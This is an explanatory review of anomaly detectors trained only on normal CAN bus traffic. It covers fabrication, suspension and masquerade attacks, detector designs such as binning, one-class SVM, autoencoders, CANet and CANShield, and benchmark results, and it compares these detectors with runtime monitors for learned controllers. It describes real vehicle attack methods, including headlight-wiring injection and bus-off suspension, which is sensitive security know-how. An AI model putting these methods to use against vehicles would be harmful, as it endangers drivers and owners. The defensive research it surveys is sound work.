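# Can anomaly detectors trained only on normal car-network traffic serve as runtime monitors for learned controllers?

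## What are normal-data-only detectors, and why compare those on car networks with monitors for learned controllers?

A normal-data-only detector, also called a one-class detector, is a program trained only on examples of normal operation. It learns a statistical model of those examples and flags whatever departs from it, so its builders need no examples of the problems it should catch. Car security researchers use such detectors to look for attacks in the messages between a car's computers. Researchers in robotics and automated driving use much the same idea to raise an alarm when a neural network that steers a vehicle or moves a robot receives an input unlike its training data.

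### The CAN bus

A passenger car routinely contains more than 80 small computers, called electronic control units, according to *can-train-and-test* (Lampe and Meng, 2023), a public collection of recorded car traffic. These units run the engine, brakes, airbags and door locks, and they exchange data mainly over the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, a twisted pair of wires they all share. The German supplier Bosch released the CAN standard in 1986 to reduce wiring. *SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 150 papers on CAN security, points out that cars had no connection to the outside world at the time.

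A message on the bus is called a frame. In the classic format, a frame carries an identifier, usually 11 bits long, and up to eight bytes of data. The identifier indicates what kind of content follows, and normally only one control unit sends frames with a given identifier. Frames are broadcast, so every unit receives every frame and ignores those it doesn't need. If two units start sending at the same moment, the frame with the lower identifier goes first. Each unit sends its identifier bit by bit, a 0 overrides a 1 on the wires, and a unit whose 1 is overridden stops and waits.

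Most of this traffic is repetitive. *Addressing the Lack of Comparability & Testing in CAN Intrusion Detection Research* (Verma, Iannacone and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a control unit that sends engine speed, road speed and the odometer reading under one identifier every 0.05 seconds, and the angles of the accelerator and brake pedals under another every 0.01 seconds. A high-speed bus can carry more than 2,000 frames a second on average, according to *Deep Defence on Wheels* (Khandelwal and Shreejith, 2026). The traffic's regularity is the main reason to think a program could learn what normal traffic looks like.

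The protocol cannot check who sent a frame. Khandelwal and Shreejith give the example that the entertainment system could send a frame that signals the engine has stopped, and the other units would accept it as valid. The bus also doesn't encrypt anything, so an attacker who controls one unit can read and copy all the traffic.

### Three families of attack

Verma and colleagues sort attacks on the bus into fabrication, suspension and masquerade, a division that much of the field uses.

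In a fabrication attack the attacker adds frames while the true sender goes on transmitting. The security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek did this to a Toyota Prius. They flooded the bus with false messages from the collision-prevention system, and the car applied its brakes. Thieves have used fabrication too. Althunayyan, Javed and Rana (2025), in *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network*, recount the theft of a Toyota RAV4 belonging to Ian Tabor, himself a security researcher: the attackers reached the bus through exposed wiring near the headlight and injected frames that unlocked the doors and started the engine. Tabor later bought one of the devices on sale for such thefts. It contained about $10 of components and sold for as much as $5,400, according to The Drive's *Shadetree Hackers Are Stealing Cars by Injecting Code Into Headlight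 Wiring*. (Lampe and Meng wrote in 2023 that they knew of no car attacks in the wild. That is no longer a safe thing to say.)

In a fabrication attack, true and false frames arrive under the same identifier and contradict each other. Receivers generally act on the latest frame, so the attacker must either send false frames very often or send one directly after each true frame. The second method is stealthier, but it still doubles the number of frames under that identifier, so a detector that looks only at timing could detect it.

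A suspension attack stops a unit from sending. If an attacker silences the unit that reports the pedal angles, the systems that rely on pedal data no longer receive updates. Every frame left on the bus is genuine, so the only trace is the absence of the hundred frames the unit used to send each second. An attacker can do this by exploiting the protocol's error handling. Serag and colleagues explain that a unit adds 8 to a counter for each failed transmission and drops off the bus once the counter passes 255, so 32 failures in a row are enough. The attacker can cause those failures by deliberately colliding with the victim's frames.

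In a masquerade attack, the attacker silences the true sender and then transmits false data under its identifier at its usual rate. Miller and Valasek needed this for their remote attack on a Jeep Cherokee. Their method from the Prius failed because the Jeep's braking unit switched collision prevention off when it received contradictory messages. In a well-made masquerade, the identifiers and their timing look normal, so a detector has to examine the data bytes or physical traces such as the sender's voltage pattern.

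Cars would still need intrusion detection if CAN were replaced. Serag and colleagues examined three newer in-vehicle networks and found that most of CAN's security problems carry over, because they come from using a single shared channel or from vehicles in general. Adding cryptography to cars already on the road means re-engineering them, whereas a detector can be added as one more unit on the bus. *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* (2026) cites the UN vehicle regulation R155 and the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434, both of which now treat intrusion detection as an essential complement to other protections.

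### Why train on normal traffic alone?

One way to build a detector is to collect recordings of attacks, label them, and train a classifier to tell them from normal traffic and from one another. This is more common than training on normal traffic alone. Of the 85 papers that Althunayyan and colleagues reviewed, 38 dealt with known attacks and 27 with unknown ones; most of the rest combined the two or trained models across many vehicles without pooling their data. Classifiers reach high accuracy with few false alarms on the attacks they were trained on. But a classifier trained on flooding and false gear readings has no category for a silenced brake sensor, and may well label it normal.

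Attack recordings are also hard to obtain. Crude injection is easy, since anyone can plug a device into a car's diagnostic port and send frames. Causing a chosen physical effect is harder because manufacturers keep the meaning of the data bytes secret and change it between models, so researchers must decode each car afresh. They also need a closed track or a rolling road for safety, they may ruin a control unit, and publication can bring legal trouble. When Verma and colleagues surveyed the field in 2020, they found six public datasets with labelled attacks, in which the only real attacks on real cars were fabrication attacks. Their own dataset, ROAD, added subtler attacks, but even its masquerade attacks are partly simulated, because the team injected false frames into a real car's traffic and then deleted the true ones from the recording.

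Collecting normal traffic, by contrast, takes little more than driving around. *One-Class Classification for Intrusion Detection on Vehicular Networks* (2023) trains only on bus data recorded under normal behaviour. In principle, a detector trained this way can flag an attack that nobody has yet devised, provided the attack disturbs something the detector measures. The normal-data-only half of Khandelwal and Shreejith's system, for example, reads sequences of identifiers, so it would miss a masquerade that leaves their order unchanged.

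An alarm from a detector trained without labels indicates only that something is unusual. It does not distinguish an attack from a failing sensor or a manoeuvre missing from the training recordings, and it gives little help in choosing a response. Khandelwal and Shreejith address this by running a classifier for known attacks beside the normal-data-only detector on the same chip.

Training only on normal traffic also does not guarantee that attacks played no part in building the detector. Developers may still use labelled attacks to choose the threshold, the anomaly score above which an alarm sounds. Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, trained five detectors only on attack-free traffic, but for those that output a score, they chose the threshold that gave the best result on labelled data. An attack is unseen, in the strict sense, if it was not used to train the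 detector, choose the model or set the threshold, even if the attack is already known elsewhere.

### Learned controllers and runtime monitors

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data. One example is a neural network that computes a steering angle from a car's front-camera image, after training on recordings of people driving in dry weather by day. Suppose the car reaches a flooded stretch of road one evening, where water hides the lane markings and reflects the headlights of oncoming cars. The network still outputs a steering angle, because it computes one for any image, and there may be nothing unusual about that angle. The image of the flooded road is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the controller's training data.

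A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches a system in operation and raises an alarm when the system may be unsafe. For the steering network, one could fit a monitor to the training images alone. It would score each new image by how far it departs from them, and a score above some threshold would raise an alarm and trigger a fallback, such as handing control to the driver. This normal-data-only detector is appealing for the same reasons as one on the bus. Recordings of good driving are plentiful, crashes are expensive to stage, and future failures may differ from past ones.

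The two problems are similar but differ in two ways. First, an attacker on the car network can study the detector and design frames to evade it, while a flooded road isn't designed to evade a controller's monitor. Second, they differ in what has to be detected. An injected frame is an attack whether or not it has any effect, so whoever recorded the attack knows exactly which frames should raise an alarm. An unfamiliar image doesn't always lead to a failure. The controller may steer through the flood correctly, and it may also drift out of its lane on a road it has seen many times.

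### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Both fields use the same few measures. The counts below are invented to illustrate them, for a detector that classified 10,000 windows. A window is a short stretch of traffic that the detector classifies as a whole.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack windows | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal windows | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, which here is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, which is 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Here, 90 of the 288 alarms were correct, so precision is only about 31% despite the 2% false-positive rate.

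Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, comes to about 98%. It is a poor guide when attacks are rare, since a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99% on the same windows. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging two rates, recall and the share of normal cases left alone:

balanced accuracy = (recall + (1 − false-positive rate)) / 2

For the table, this gives (90% + 98%) / 2 = 94%. The silent detector and one that raises an alarm at everything both get 50%.

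Many papers instead report the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. It is twice the number of correct alarms, divided by the sum of that figure, the false alarms and the misses. For the table, it is about 46%. F1 can make a detector look better than it is when attacks are common in the test data. On recordings from a Kia Soul, Koltai and colleagues measured an F1 score of 79.58% for a detector based on regular associations between messages. Its balanced accuracy was 50.00%, the same as that of a detector that always raises an alarm.

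All these figures depend on what counts as one case. Koltai and colleagues label a window as an attack if it contains at least one malicious frame, and they warn that scoring by window can inflate apparent performance. On a bus with 2,000 frames a second, a one-second window with a single malicious frame counts as one attack, and one alarm anywhere in that second counts as full success. A false-positive rate of 2% also means something different for windows than for frames. For a learned controller, the natural case is often a rollout, one complete run of the controller on a task, during which a monitor may have hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm.

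### Two separate questions

Whether a detector on the CAN bus could monitor a learned controller depends on what data reaches the bus. A learned steering controller's command may travel as a frame to the steering unit, but the camera image used to compute it normally does not travel on the bus. If the command is dangerous but comes from the right sender, at the usual rate and within the usual range of angles, the bus traffic may look entirely normal.

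Even if a bus detector were useless for guarding a steering network, its record could still help predict how similarly built monitors will do on the controller's own inputs, because both must define normal without examples of the abnormal. Researchers can use public recordings of bus traffic to count misses and false alarms and to rerun one another's methods. Koltai and colleagues did so with five detectors and seven public datasets, though not every detector suited every dataset. No method was best on every dataset, and some that were nearly perfect on the data from their original papers did much worse on other data.

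## How does a bus detector learn normal traffic and decide to raise an alarm?

A detector trained only on normal CAN bus traffic turns recent frames into numbers, such as the time gaps between them or the speeds and pedal angles they carry. It computes an anomaly score from those numbers and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The choice of numbers largely determines which attacks the detector can catch, because an attack that leaves them unchanged cannot change the score. Published designs range from a one-line timing rule to neural networks that reconstruct sensor readings.

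### Timing: the binning rule

Most identifiers appear on the bus at a fixed rate, so extra frames shorten the gaps between them. Blevins, Moriano and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Based CAN Intrusion Detection Benchmark*, compared four detectors that use only these gaps. The best of them, which they call binning, needs one learned number per identifier: μ, the average gap between its frames in normal traffic. The detector also stores the arrival times of the last five frames with that identifier. When a sixth arrives, it applies this rule:

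alarm if (time from the first to the last of the six frames) < α × μ

Six frames enclose five gaps, so in normal traffic they span about 5μ, or about 0.05 seconds for an identifier that a control unit sends every 0.01 seconds. If an attacker places a false frame directly after each true one, six frames soon span little more than 0.02 seconds. With α at 3.5, the limit is 0.035 seconds, so the detector raises an alarm because the span is below the limit.

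If at least one false frame falls between each pair of true ones, the detector at this setting reacts within three average gaps. Most identifiers appear 10 to 100 times a second, so their maximum delay is between 0.03 and 0.3 seconds. The method is light enough that Blevins and colleagues ran it on a Raspberry Pi plugged into a car's diagnostic port.

The researchers tried 18 values of α, from 1.5 to 10, on recordings of fabrication attacks against a real car. The value 3.5 gave the highest F1 score, 99.0%. The averages come from normal traffic alone, but the researchers chose α using the same attack recordings they used for scoring. They acknowledge that they do not address how to set the threshold without attack data.

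Two of the four detectors used more refined statistics and did much worse. They fitted a probability curve to the normal gaps between messages and flagged gaps that were improbable under that curve. A few identifiers occasionally go a minute or more without a message, and these long gaps badly distorted the curves. Even after the team removed the long gaps from the training data, the best F1 scores were only 26% and 28%.

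Binning misses every masquerade attack that keeps the original rate. It also misses suspension attacks, because the rule reacts only to frames that arrive too close together and a silenced unit sends no frames. The study does not cover identifiers without a regular rate.

### The one-class support vector machine

Binning checks one identifier at a time against a handwritten rule, while a one-class support vector machine considers many measurements together and fits a boundary around the normal ones. *One-Class Classification for Intrusion Detection on Vehicular Networks* computes three measurements per identifier over each window of traffic: how often it appears, the average gap between its frames, and the standard deviation of its transmission times. A car with 50 identifiers would yield 150 numbers per window, so each window becomes a point in 150-dimensional space.

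The method first maps each point x to φ(x) in another space, usually one with many more dimensions. There it looks for a flat boundary that has nearly all the normal points on one side and the origin on the other, as far from the origin as possible. With n normal windows x₁ to xₙ, training solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

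The vector w gives the direction of the boundary, and w and ρ together fix its distance from the origin. Each ξᵢ measures how far a training point lies on the wrong side, so the sum penalizes leaving normal windows out. (*Adaptive Hybrid Heterogeneous IDS for 6LoWPAN* (2022), a paper on intrusion detection in low-power wireless networks, prints the same objective with γ in place of the standard n.) In use, the detector raises an alarm if w·φ(x) < ρ. With the common choice of mapping, the flat boundary in the new space corresponds to a closed surface around the normal points in the original space.

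Before training, the developer sets ν, a number between 0 and 1 that caps the share of training points left outside the boundary. *Representation Learning for Content-Sensitive Anomaly Detection in Industrial Networks* (2022) gives the example of ν = 0.1, which lets at most 10% of the training samples fall outside. The same setting makes at least 10% of the samples "support vectors", the points that determine where the boundary runs. A small ν penalises each excluded point more heavily, which pushes the boundary outwards.

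Support vector data description, a closely related method, instead fits a sphere with centre a and radius R. It minimises R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ. The constant C sets the trade-off between keeping the sphere small and leaving few normal points outside it.

ν is a target upper limit on the false-positive rate, and it applies only to data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999) set out to find a region that a new point from that distribution would fall outside with a probability of at most ν. If the recordings contain only summer driving, the false-positive rate on the first day of snow could exceed ν.

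Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort (2015), in *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation*, warn that a one-class SVM can perform poorly with few samples. Training also becomes slow as the number of samples grows. When Lampe and Meng tried the method on their large collection of car traffic, training ran past their six-day limit.

The measurements determine which attacks the boundary can catch. The three timing measurements deliberately exclude the data bytes so that the method works on any car without decoding its messages. As a result, a masquerade at the usual rate produces an ordinary point well inside the boundary. Althunayyan and colleagues describe a similar 2019 detector by Avatefipour and colleagues, which also reacts to changes such as an identifier appearing too often. A silenced unit should in principle register too, because its message frequency drops, but Koltai and colleagues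 got poor results on suspension attacks when they rebuilt the 2019 detector.

### An autoencoder on identifier sequences

Timing measurements don't capture the order in which different identifiers appear, but an autoencoder can learn it. An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder that compresses the input into a shorter code and a decoder that tries to rebuild the input from that code. The code is too small to hold everything, so training on normal traffic favours the patterns that recur in that traffic. The detector relies on the assumption that the network will rebuild normal traffic well and attack traffic badly. It uses the size of the mismatch, called the reconstruction error, as the anomaly score.

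Khandelwal and Shreejith built such a detector and documented its calibration unusually fully. Their input is a block of 100 consecutive identifiers. Each identifier takes 12 binary digits, so a block is a grid of 1,200 zeros and ones. Two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the grid to pick up local patterns, compress it, and further layers expand it again. The anomaly score is the Hamming distance between the original grid and the rebuilt one, that is, the number of digits that differ:

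score = number of positions where the original digit ≠ the rebuilt digit

They used recordings from a Hyundai Sonata and a Chevrolet Spark and trained a separate model for each. They left out a third car, a Kia Soul, because it had too little normal traffic. For each car, they trained the network on 75% of the normal traffic, used 15% to choose the best version of the network during training, and kept the remaining 10% (150 blocks per car) as the calibration set.

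With the network fixed, they tried thresholds from 0 to 100 wrong digits on the calibration blocks and kept the smallest one that raised no false alarm, which was 68 for the Sonata and 49 for the Spark. They then reduced the network's numbers to 8-bit precision so that it would run on a small programmable chip. Rounding changes the reconstruction errors, so they repeated the calibration and got 73 and 52. For the Sonata, about 6% of the digits in a block may be wrong before the alarm sounds. They used no attack traffic in any of these steps, so the attacks in the final test were new to the detector. Because they chose the threshold to avoid false alarms on the 150 calibration blocks, the lack of false alarms there is weak evidence of how the detector behaves on fresh traffic, and the Spark model did raise false alarms in the later test.

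The test traffic contained three kinds of attack. Flooding swamps the bus with high-priority frames, fuzzing sends frames with random identifiers and data, and the "malfunction" attack injects frames with identifiers chosen for the particular car. The counts below show how many attack blocks raised an alarm.

| Unseen attack | Recall, Sonata | Recall, Spark |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 412 of 415 (99.28%) | 442 of 442 (100%) |
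| Fuzzing | 392 of 394 (99.5%) | 183 of 183 (100%) |
| Malfunction | 393 of 417 (94.24%) | 294 of 311 (94.53%) |

Khandelwal and Shreejith's results summary lists 98.39% recall and 100% precision for fuzzing on the Spark. Their counts give the reverse, so they probably swapped the two figures.

These rates are high for a detector that had never processed an attack, but flooding and fuzzing are conspicuous. The fuzzing attack adds a random frame every 0.3 milliseconds, which is over 3,000 a second and more than many buses carry in normal use. A block of 100 frames recorded during such an attack is very unlikely to look normal. The detector missed 5 to 6% of the attack blocks in the malfunction attack, which uses plausible identifiers. The figures come from one trained model per car and one split of the data, so they don't show how much the results would vary with another model or split.

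The autoencoder's input contains no data bytes, and Khandelwal and Shreejith say that detection of payload-only attacks, which change only the contents of frames, is "not established". The classifier they run beside the autoencoder does read the data bytes, but it learned from labelled attacks, and they do not promise that it will recognise new kinds of payload attack.

Autoencoders have another weakness, which better inputs would not fix. Detection relies on them rebuilding attacks badly, but Rajapaksha, Kalutarage and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond vanilla* that ordinary autoencoders often generalise too well and rebuild anomalous traffic with little error, so the attack goes unnoticed. To fix this, they place a second, shallow autoencoder inside the code layer of the first and pair the combined model with a separate network that predicts the next identifier.

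### Reconstructing the signals: CANet and CANShield

CANet and CANShield examine the data bytes, where a well-made masquerade leaves traces. The bytes of one frame usually hold several signals, such as a wheel speed or a pedal angle. Many signals depend on one another. For example, the wheels of a car on a straight road turn at nearly the same speed, and the engine speed follows from the gear and the road speed. An attacker who falsifies only one of these signals breaks its relation to the others.

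Hanselmann, Dormann and colleagues (2019), in *CANet*, turned this into a detector. The obstacle is that only one frame arrives at a time, so most signals have no new value at any given moment. CANet therefore gives each identifier its own recurrent network, a type of neural network that keeps a memory of earlier inputs. When a frame arrives, the network for its identifier takes in the new signal values and updates its own part of a shared vector, which represents the state of the whole car. Further layers use the entire vector to reconstruct the signals of all identifiers. For the frame that has just arrived, with signal values s₁ to sₖ and reconstructions ŝ₁ to ŝₖ, the error is

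error = (ŝ₁ − s₁)² + (ŝ₂ − s₂)² + … + (ŝₖ − sₖ)²

Training on normal traffic makes this error small. CANet sets a separate alarm threshold for each signal at the 99.99th percentile of its squared errors on normal data kept out of training, so about one in 10,000 of those errors exceeds it. CANet raises an alarm if the latest squared error of any signal exceeds that signal's threshold. Hanselmann and colleagues warn that this rule suits only a modest number of signals, because every added signal is another chance of a false alarm. With 20 signals whose errors were independent, false alarms would occur at about 0.2% of time steps (20 × 0.01%).

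CANet's developers tested it on a real car and on SynCAN, a synthetic dataset that they published. One of their attacks, playback, overwrites a signal with values recorded earlier from the same car, so every value is genuine and the sequence looks natural on its own. The best versions of CANet still flagged about 90% of the affected time steps on SynCAN. In one example, the false signal disrupted the reconstruction of two other signals that depended on it, while the reconstruction of a fourth, unrelated signal stayed accurate. The example also shows that a good playback is close to undetectable if CANet watches no related signal. For the real car, the developers had chosen 20 signals, each related to at least one of the others.

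CANet does poorly on suspension attacks. It doesn't use frame arrival times, and a missing frame produces no error of its own. Its best version flagged 61% of the affected time steps on SynCAN and 25% on the real car.

Shahriar, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *CANShield*, treat the signals as a picture. Each row is a signal and each column a time step, and a step is the arrival of one frame. Where a signal has no new value, CANShield repeats the last one. A convolutional autoencoder then rebuilds the picture. Its filters cover only three rows by three columns, so the designers sort the rows to put strongly correlated signals next to each other. The error is the absolute difference in each cell:

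error for signal i at step j = |original value − rebuilt value|

The simplest score would be the average over all cells, but a false value in one signal can get lost in it. CANShield instead counts in three stages, with a picture 50 steps wide:

1. A cell counts as abnormal if its error exceeds the 95th percentile of that signal's errors on normal data. In normal traffic this happens in two or three of the 50 steps on average.
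2. A signal counts as abnormal if it has more abnormal cells than in 99% of normal pictures.
3. The score is the share of signals that are abnormal, averaged over three autoencoders that view the traffic at different time scales. An alarm follows if the score exceeds a final limit.

SynCAN has 20 signals, and the limits that worked best on it were between 0.05 and 0.2, or one to four abnormal signals. A signal that freezes within its normal range therefore counts only if it disturbs neighbouring signals or stays frozen for long enough.

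Shahriar and colleagues computed the percentiles from normal traffic but chose which ones to use by comparing results on attacks. For ROAD, the dataset of attacks on a real car, they built the picture from the seven signals that the attacks had targeted, plus two correlated signals for each. A carmaker would have to pick the signals without knowing which ones an attacker will target, and an attack on a signal that wasn't included might go unnoticed. Both teams' strong results on SynCAN did not fully carry over to real recordings when Koltai and colleagues repeated the tests.

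Both detectors need decoded signals, so anyone but the carmaker must first reverse-engineer the data bytes. Both also check whether signals relate to each other as they did in training. A dangerous manoeuvre may therefore get a low anomaly score if its steering angle, wheel speeds and pedal positions all agree and similar combinations occurred in the normal recordings.

### What a longer window gains, and the delay it adds

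The developer has to choose how much traffic a detector examines together, except with Binning, which always uses six frames, and CANet, which scores each frame as it arrives and holds the earlier traffic in its networks' memory. Khandelwal and Shreejith found that the autoencoder could not learn enough of the normal pattern from blocks of 10 or 50 identifiers. Blocks of more than 100 took too long to fill.

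Filling a block takes far longer than analysing it. Khandelwal and Shreejith's chip analyses each block of 100 frames in 0.42 milliseconds, while the next block is filling. At 2,000 frames a second, a block takes 50 milliseconds to fill. (They state that a block covers 1 millisecond at the peak rate of 10,000 frames a second, but the correct figure is 10 milliseconds.) An attack that starts early in a block therefore goes unreported until the block is complete, and a faster chip would hardly shorten the delay.

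CANShield offers a cleaner view of what length does for detection, because its autoencoders all examine 50 columns but space them differently. One takes every frame and so covers 50 frames. Another takes every tenth and covers 500, which at 2,000 frames a second is a quarter of a second. Shahriar and colleagues measured the recall of each on SynCAN, counted in pictures, with a false-positive rate of at most 1%:

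| Attack | Every frame | Every 5th frame | Every 10th frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 58.1% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Suspension | 16.6% | 82.0% | 84.6% |
| Masquerade, constant value | 42.0% | 48.2% | 42.9% |
| Masquerade, slow drift | 36.1% | 35.3% | 24.7% |
| Masquerade, playback | 65.7% | 59.4% | 58.9% |

The detector catches most suspension attacks with the longer view but misses most of them with the shorter one. A missing message is hard to recognise in 50 frames because many identifiers would not have been due in that time anyway. The longer view is worse for a slow drift or a playback, because it skips nine frames in ten and loses the fine detail that shows the false signal diverging from related signals. CANShield therefore combines three time scales.

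Unlike the block detector, CANShield updates its picture with every frame, so it can raise an alarm before an attack fills the whole window. It still has to wait until enough cells are abnormal, which took up to a couple of seconds for some SynCAN attacks, whereas computing took about 1 millisecond on a laptop and 10 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi. Part of the delay comes from the attack itself, because a signal that drifts slowly away from its true value is almost correct at first. A threshold that is easier to cross shortens the wait but causes more false alarms.

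Long windows also make alarms less precise. An alarm for a window does not identify the frame that caused it, as Blevins and colleagues note, so the car cannot simply discard the false frame. Rajapaksha and colleagues add that a larger window includes more unrelated signals and needs more training data to cover all their variations, while a small one may leave out the identifier whose signals would have exposed the attack. Koltai and colleagues found that windows in the literature they reviewed commonly run from a few milliseconds to about 3 seconds, and they used 1 second for their own comparison. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres in that time.

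## How many unseen attacks do bus detectors catch?

Detectors trained only on normal CAN traffic catch most flooding attacks but miss many attacks that leave the timing of messages unchanged. Their results also vary greatly between cars, and a detector can be almost perfect on one public dataset but no better than guessing on another. Many published scores depend on thresholds that researchers chose using labelled attacks. In one test that used a fixed threshold setting instead, the detector CANet caught only 2.9% of attacks.

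### The same detector on different cars

Koltai and colleagues compared five detectors on seven public datasets. They tested CANet and CANShield on the three datasets with attacks that alter signal values. They tested the other three detectors, which work on raw frames, on injected frames in six datasets. One of these three learns which short sequences of identifiers normally occur, another learns which message values regularly occur together, and the third is a one-class support vector machine that uses message frequencies and other statistics.

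The table gives balanced accuracy, on which a useless detector gets 50%.

| Detector | Best dataset | ROAD | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier sequences | 99.81% (DAGA, a Volvo) | 55.60% | 50.00% (OTIDS, a Kia) |
| Association rules | 98.82% (Car-Hacking, a Hyundai) | 57.75% | 50.00% (OTIDS) |
| One-class support vector machine | 98.26% (Car-Hacking) | 96.49% | 56.59% (DAGA) |
| CANShield | 91.46% (SynCAN, synthetic) | 76.24% | 58.83% (CrySyS, a real car) |
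| CANet | 90.95% (SynCAN) | 69.65% | 66.04% (CrySyS) |

In all five cases, the best result is on a dataset that the detector's designers had used. The support vector machine fails on the Volvo recordings despite an F1 score of 97.82%, which is high because nearly every one-second window in those recordings contains attack frames.

Differences between attacks explain only part of the variation in detector performance. A dataset from Eindhoven University of Technology, CIDv2, contains the same attacks on an Opel Astra and a Renault Clio. The association-rule detector reached a balanced accuracy of 90.00% on the Renault and 50.01% on the Opel. Koltai and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the cars' normal traffic. A carmaker therefore can't assume that a detector that works on one car model will work on another, even after retraining.

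The main concern with CANet and CANShield is that they perform worse on real data than on synthetic data. The synthetic SynCAN dataset has few signals, which behave similarly, while a real car's signals differ widely. Koltai and colleagues suspect that CANet's shared vector works poorly with such varied signals.

The team rebuilt the detectors from published code and descriptions and mostly kept the default settings, so careful tuning might raise some of these scores. They tried other settings for CANet and CANShield on ROAD and CrySyS, but the gains were small. Some scores are per frame and others per window, depending on what each detector and dataset allowed, so small differences between rows mean little.

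### Loud attacks and quiet ones

Koltai and colleagues also grouped the attacks into families and averaged the F1 scores of the three raw-frame detectors across datasets:

| Attack family | Support vector machine | Association rules | Identifier sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (flooding) | 94.2% | 86.1% | 40.7% |
| Injection under a chosen identifier | 90.4% | 65.2% | 29.0% |
| Misuse of diagnostic messages | 50.3% | 53.2% | 20.4% |
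| Fuzzing | 43.1% | 79.0% | 14.6% |
| Signal manipulation | 33.8% | 69.7% | 36.5% |
| Suspension | 6.2% | 13.5% | 3.9% |
| Replay | 2.7% | 50.7% | 26.3% |

F1 falls with false alarms as well as missed attacks, so these scores are not the shares of attacks caught. A score of 2.7% still means that the detector missed nearly all the attacks, raised mostly false alarms, or both.

A flooding attack changes almost everything a detector could measure. Verma and colleagues describe the usual form, in which the attacker sends frames with the identifier 0 at a high rate. Normal control units rarely use that identifier, so its presence is suspicious. It also has the highest priority on the bus, so the flood delays or displaces other messages, which disturbs their timing. Injecting frames under a single chosen identifier is less disruptive, but it still makes that identifier abnormally frequent, and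 the support vector machine measures that frequency.

Signal manipulation leaves fewer traces. The attacker changes some of the data bytes, which the support vector machine doesn't use, so the machine's F1 score falls to 33.8%. The association rules do use the data bytes and detect this attack about as well as injection. In a replay attack, every false frame is a copy of a genuine one, so its identifier and contents both look normal. The only signs of the attack are the extra traffic and the frame's wrong timing.

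None of the three detectors did well on suspension attacks, which should be easy to catch in principle because a regular message stops arriving. The evidence is limited, since CIDv2 was the only dataset in this part of the study with suspension attacks, and its creators had simulated them by deleting frames from recordings. CANShield's longer views caught over 80% of suspension attacks on SynCAN, so the low scores may reflect these three designs more than the difficulty of the task.

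### Thresholds chosen with attack labels

Koltai and colleagues set the thresholds of their score-based detectors to maximise the F1 score on the labelled test data. This is a fair way to compare how well detectors could do, but a carmaker has no labelled examples of an attack that nobody has yet carried out. The attacks in these tests were therefore not strictly unseen.

In an appendix, the team also tested CANet with thresholds set at fixed quantiles, but they don't specify which scores they took the quantiles from. In CANet's original design, the threshold is a percentile of the errors on normal data kept out of training. If the same holds here, about 1% of normal scores should exceed a threshold at the 0.99 quantile. The table below shows the results at that quantile, with balanced accuracy in the fourth column calculated from the two columns before it.

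| Dataset | Attacks caught | Normal cases without an alarm | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy with the best-F1 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrySyS | 2.9% | 99.6% | 51.3% | 66.04% |
| ROAD | 46.2% | 76.6% | 61.4% | 69.65% |

These rows come from one of three versions of the network that the team tried. The other two caught 8.0% and 16.1% of attacks on CrySyS, and all three caught 46.2% on ROAD.

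CANet's scores on CrySyS did help distinguish attacks from normal traffic. A randomly chosen attack case scored higher than a randomly chosen normal case about 78% of the time, a measure called the AUC, while guessing would give 50%. But few attacks scored higher than the most unusual 1% of normal traffic. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but cause more false alarms, and without attack examples a developer can't tell which threshold best balances the two.

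On ROAD, the main problem is false alarms. CANet raised one on 23.4% of normal cases, compared with an expected rate of about 1%. Raising the threshold to the 0.999 quantile only reduced the rate to 22.3%. If the quantile comes from normal training traffic, the normal traffic in the test must have been quite different from the training traffic.

CANShield can perform very differently on two datasets with the same settings. Koltai and colleagues tested it with its first two limits, which are also percentiles, set at the 99th. On ROAD, it caught 55.8% of attacks with a false-positive rate of about 0.2%, calculated from its recall and balanced accuracy. On CrySyS, it caught 75.9% of attacks, but its false-positive rate was about 54%.

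A carmaker could discover such a false-positive rate before selling the car by recording more normal driving. To discover low recall, it would have to test the detector on attacks, and the result would hold only for attacks similar to those it tried.

### Unknown attacks and unknown cars

Most datasets don't separate the effect of an unfamiliar attack from that of an unfamiliar car. Lampe and Meng designed the can-train-and-test dataset to separate the two. It contains nine kinds of attack on three Chevrolets and a Subaru, and it is divided into four parts. Each part has one training set and four test sets, one for each combination of known or unknown car and known or unknown attack.

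Two classifiers trained on labelled attacks show how much this matters. One, called extra trees, combines the votes of many decision trees; the other compares each frame with its nearest neighbours in the training data. On the first part of the dataset, they recognised the following shares of attack frames:

| Test set | Extra trees | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Known vehicle, known attacks | 30.46% | 31.41% |
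| Unknown vehicle, known attacks | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Known vehicle, unknown attacks | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Unknown vehicle, unknown attacks | 0.00% | 1.48% |

Both classifiers detected nearly a third of the attack frames under familiar conditions and almost none when either the car or the attack was new. This supports training detectors on normal traffic, at least as a complement to classifiers.

It is harder to establish whether detectors trained only on normal data do better on the same test sets. The clearest example of such a detector in Lampe and Meng's benchmark, the one-class support vector machine, didn't finish training. Among the methods that use no labels, the clustering algorithm BIRCH appears to excel, with a listed F1 score of 99.84% for unknown attacks on an unknown vehicle, the highest of all the models.

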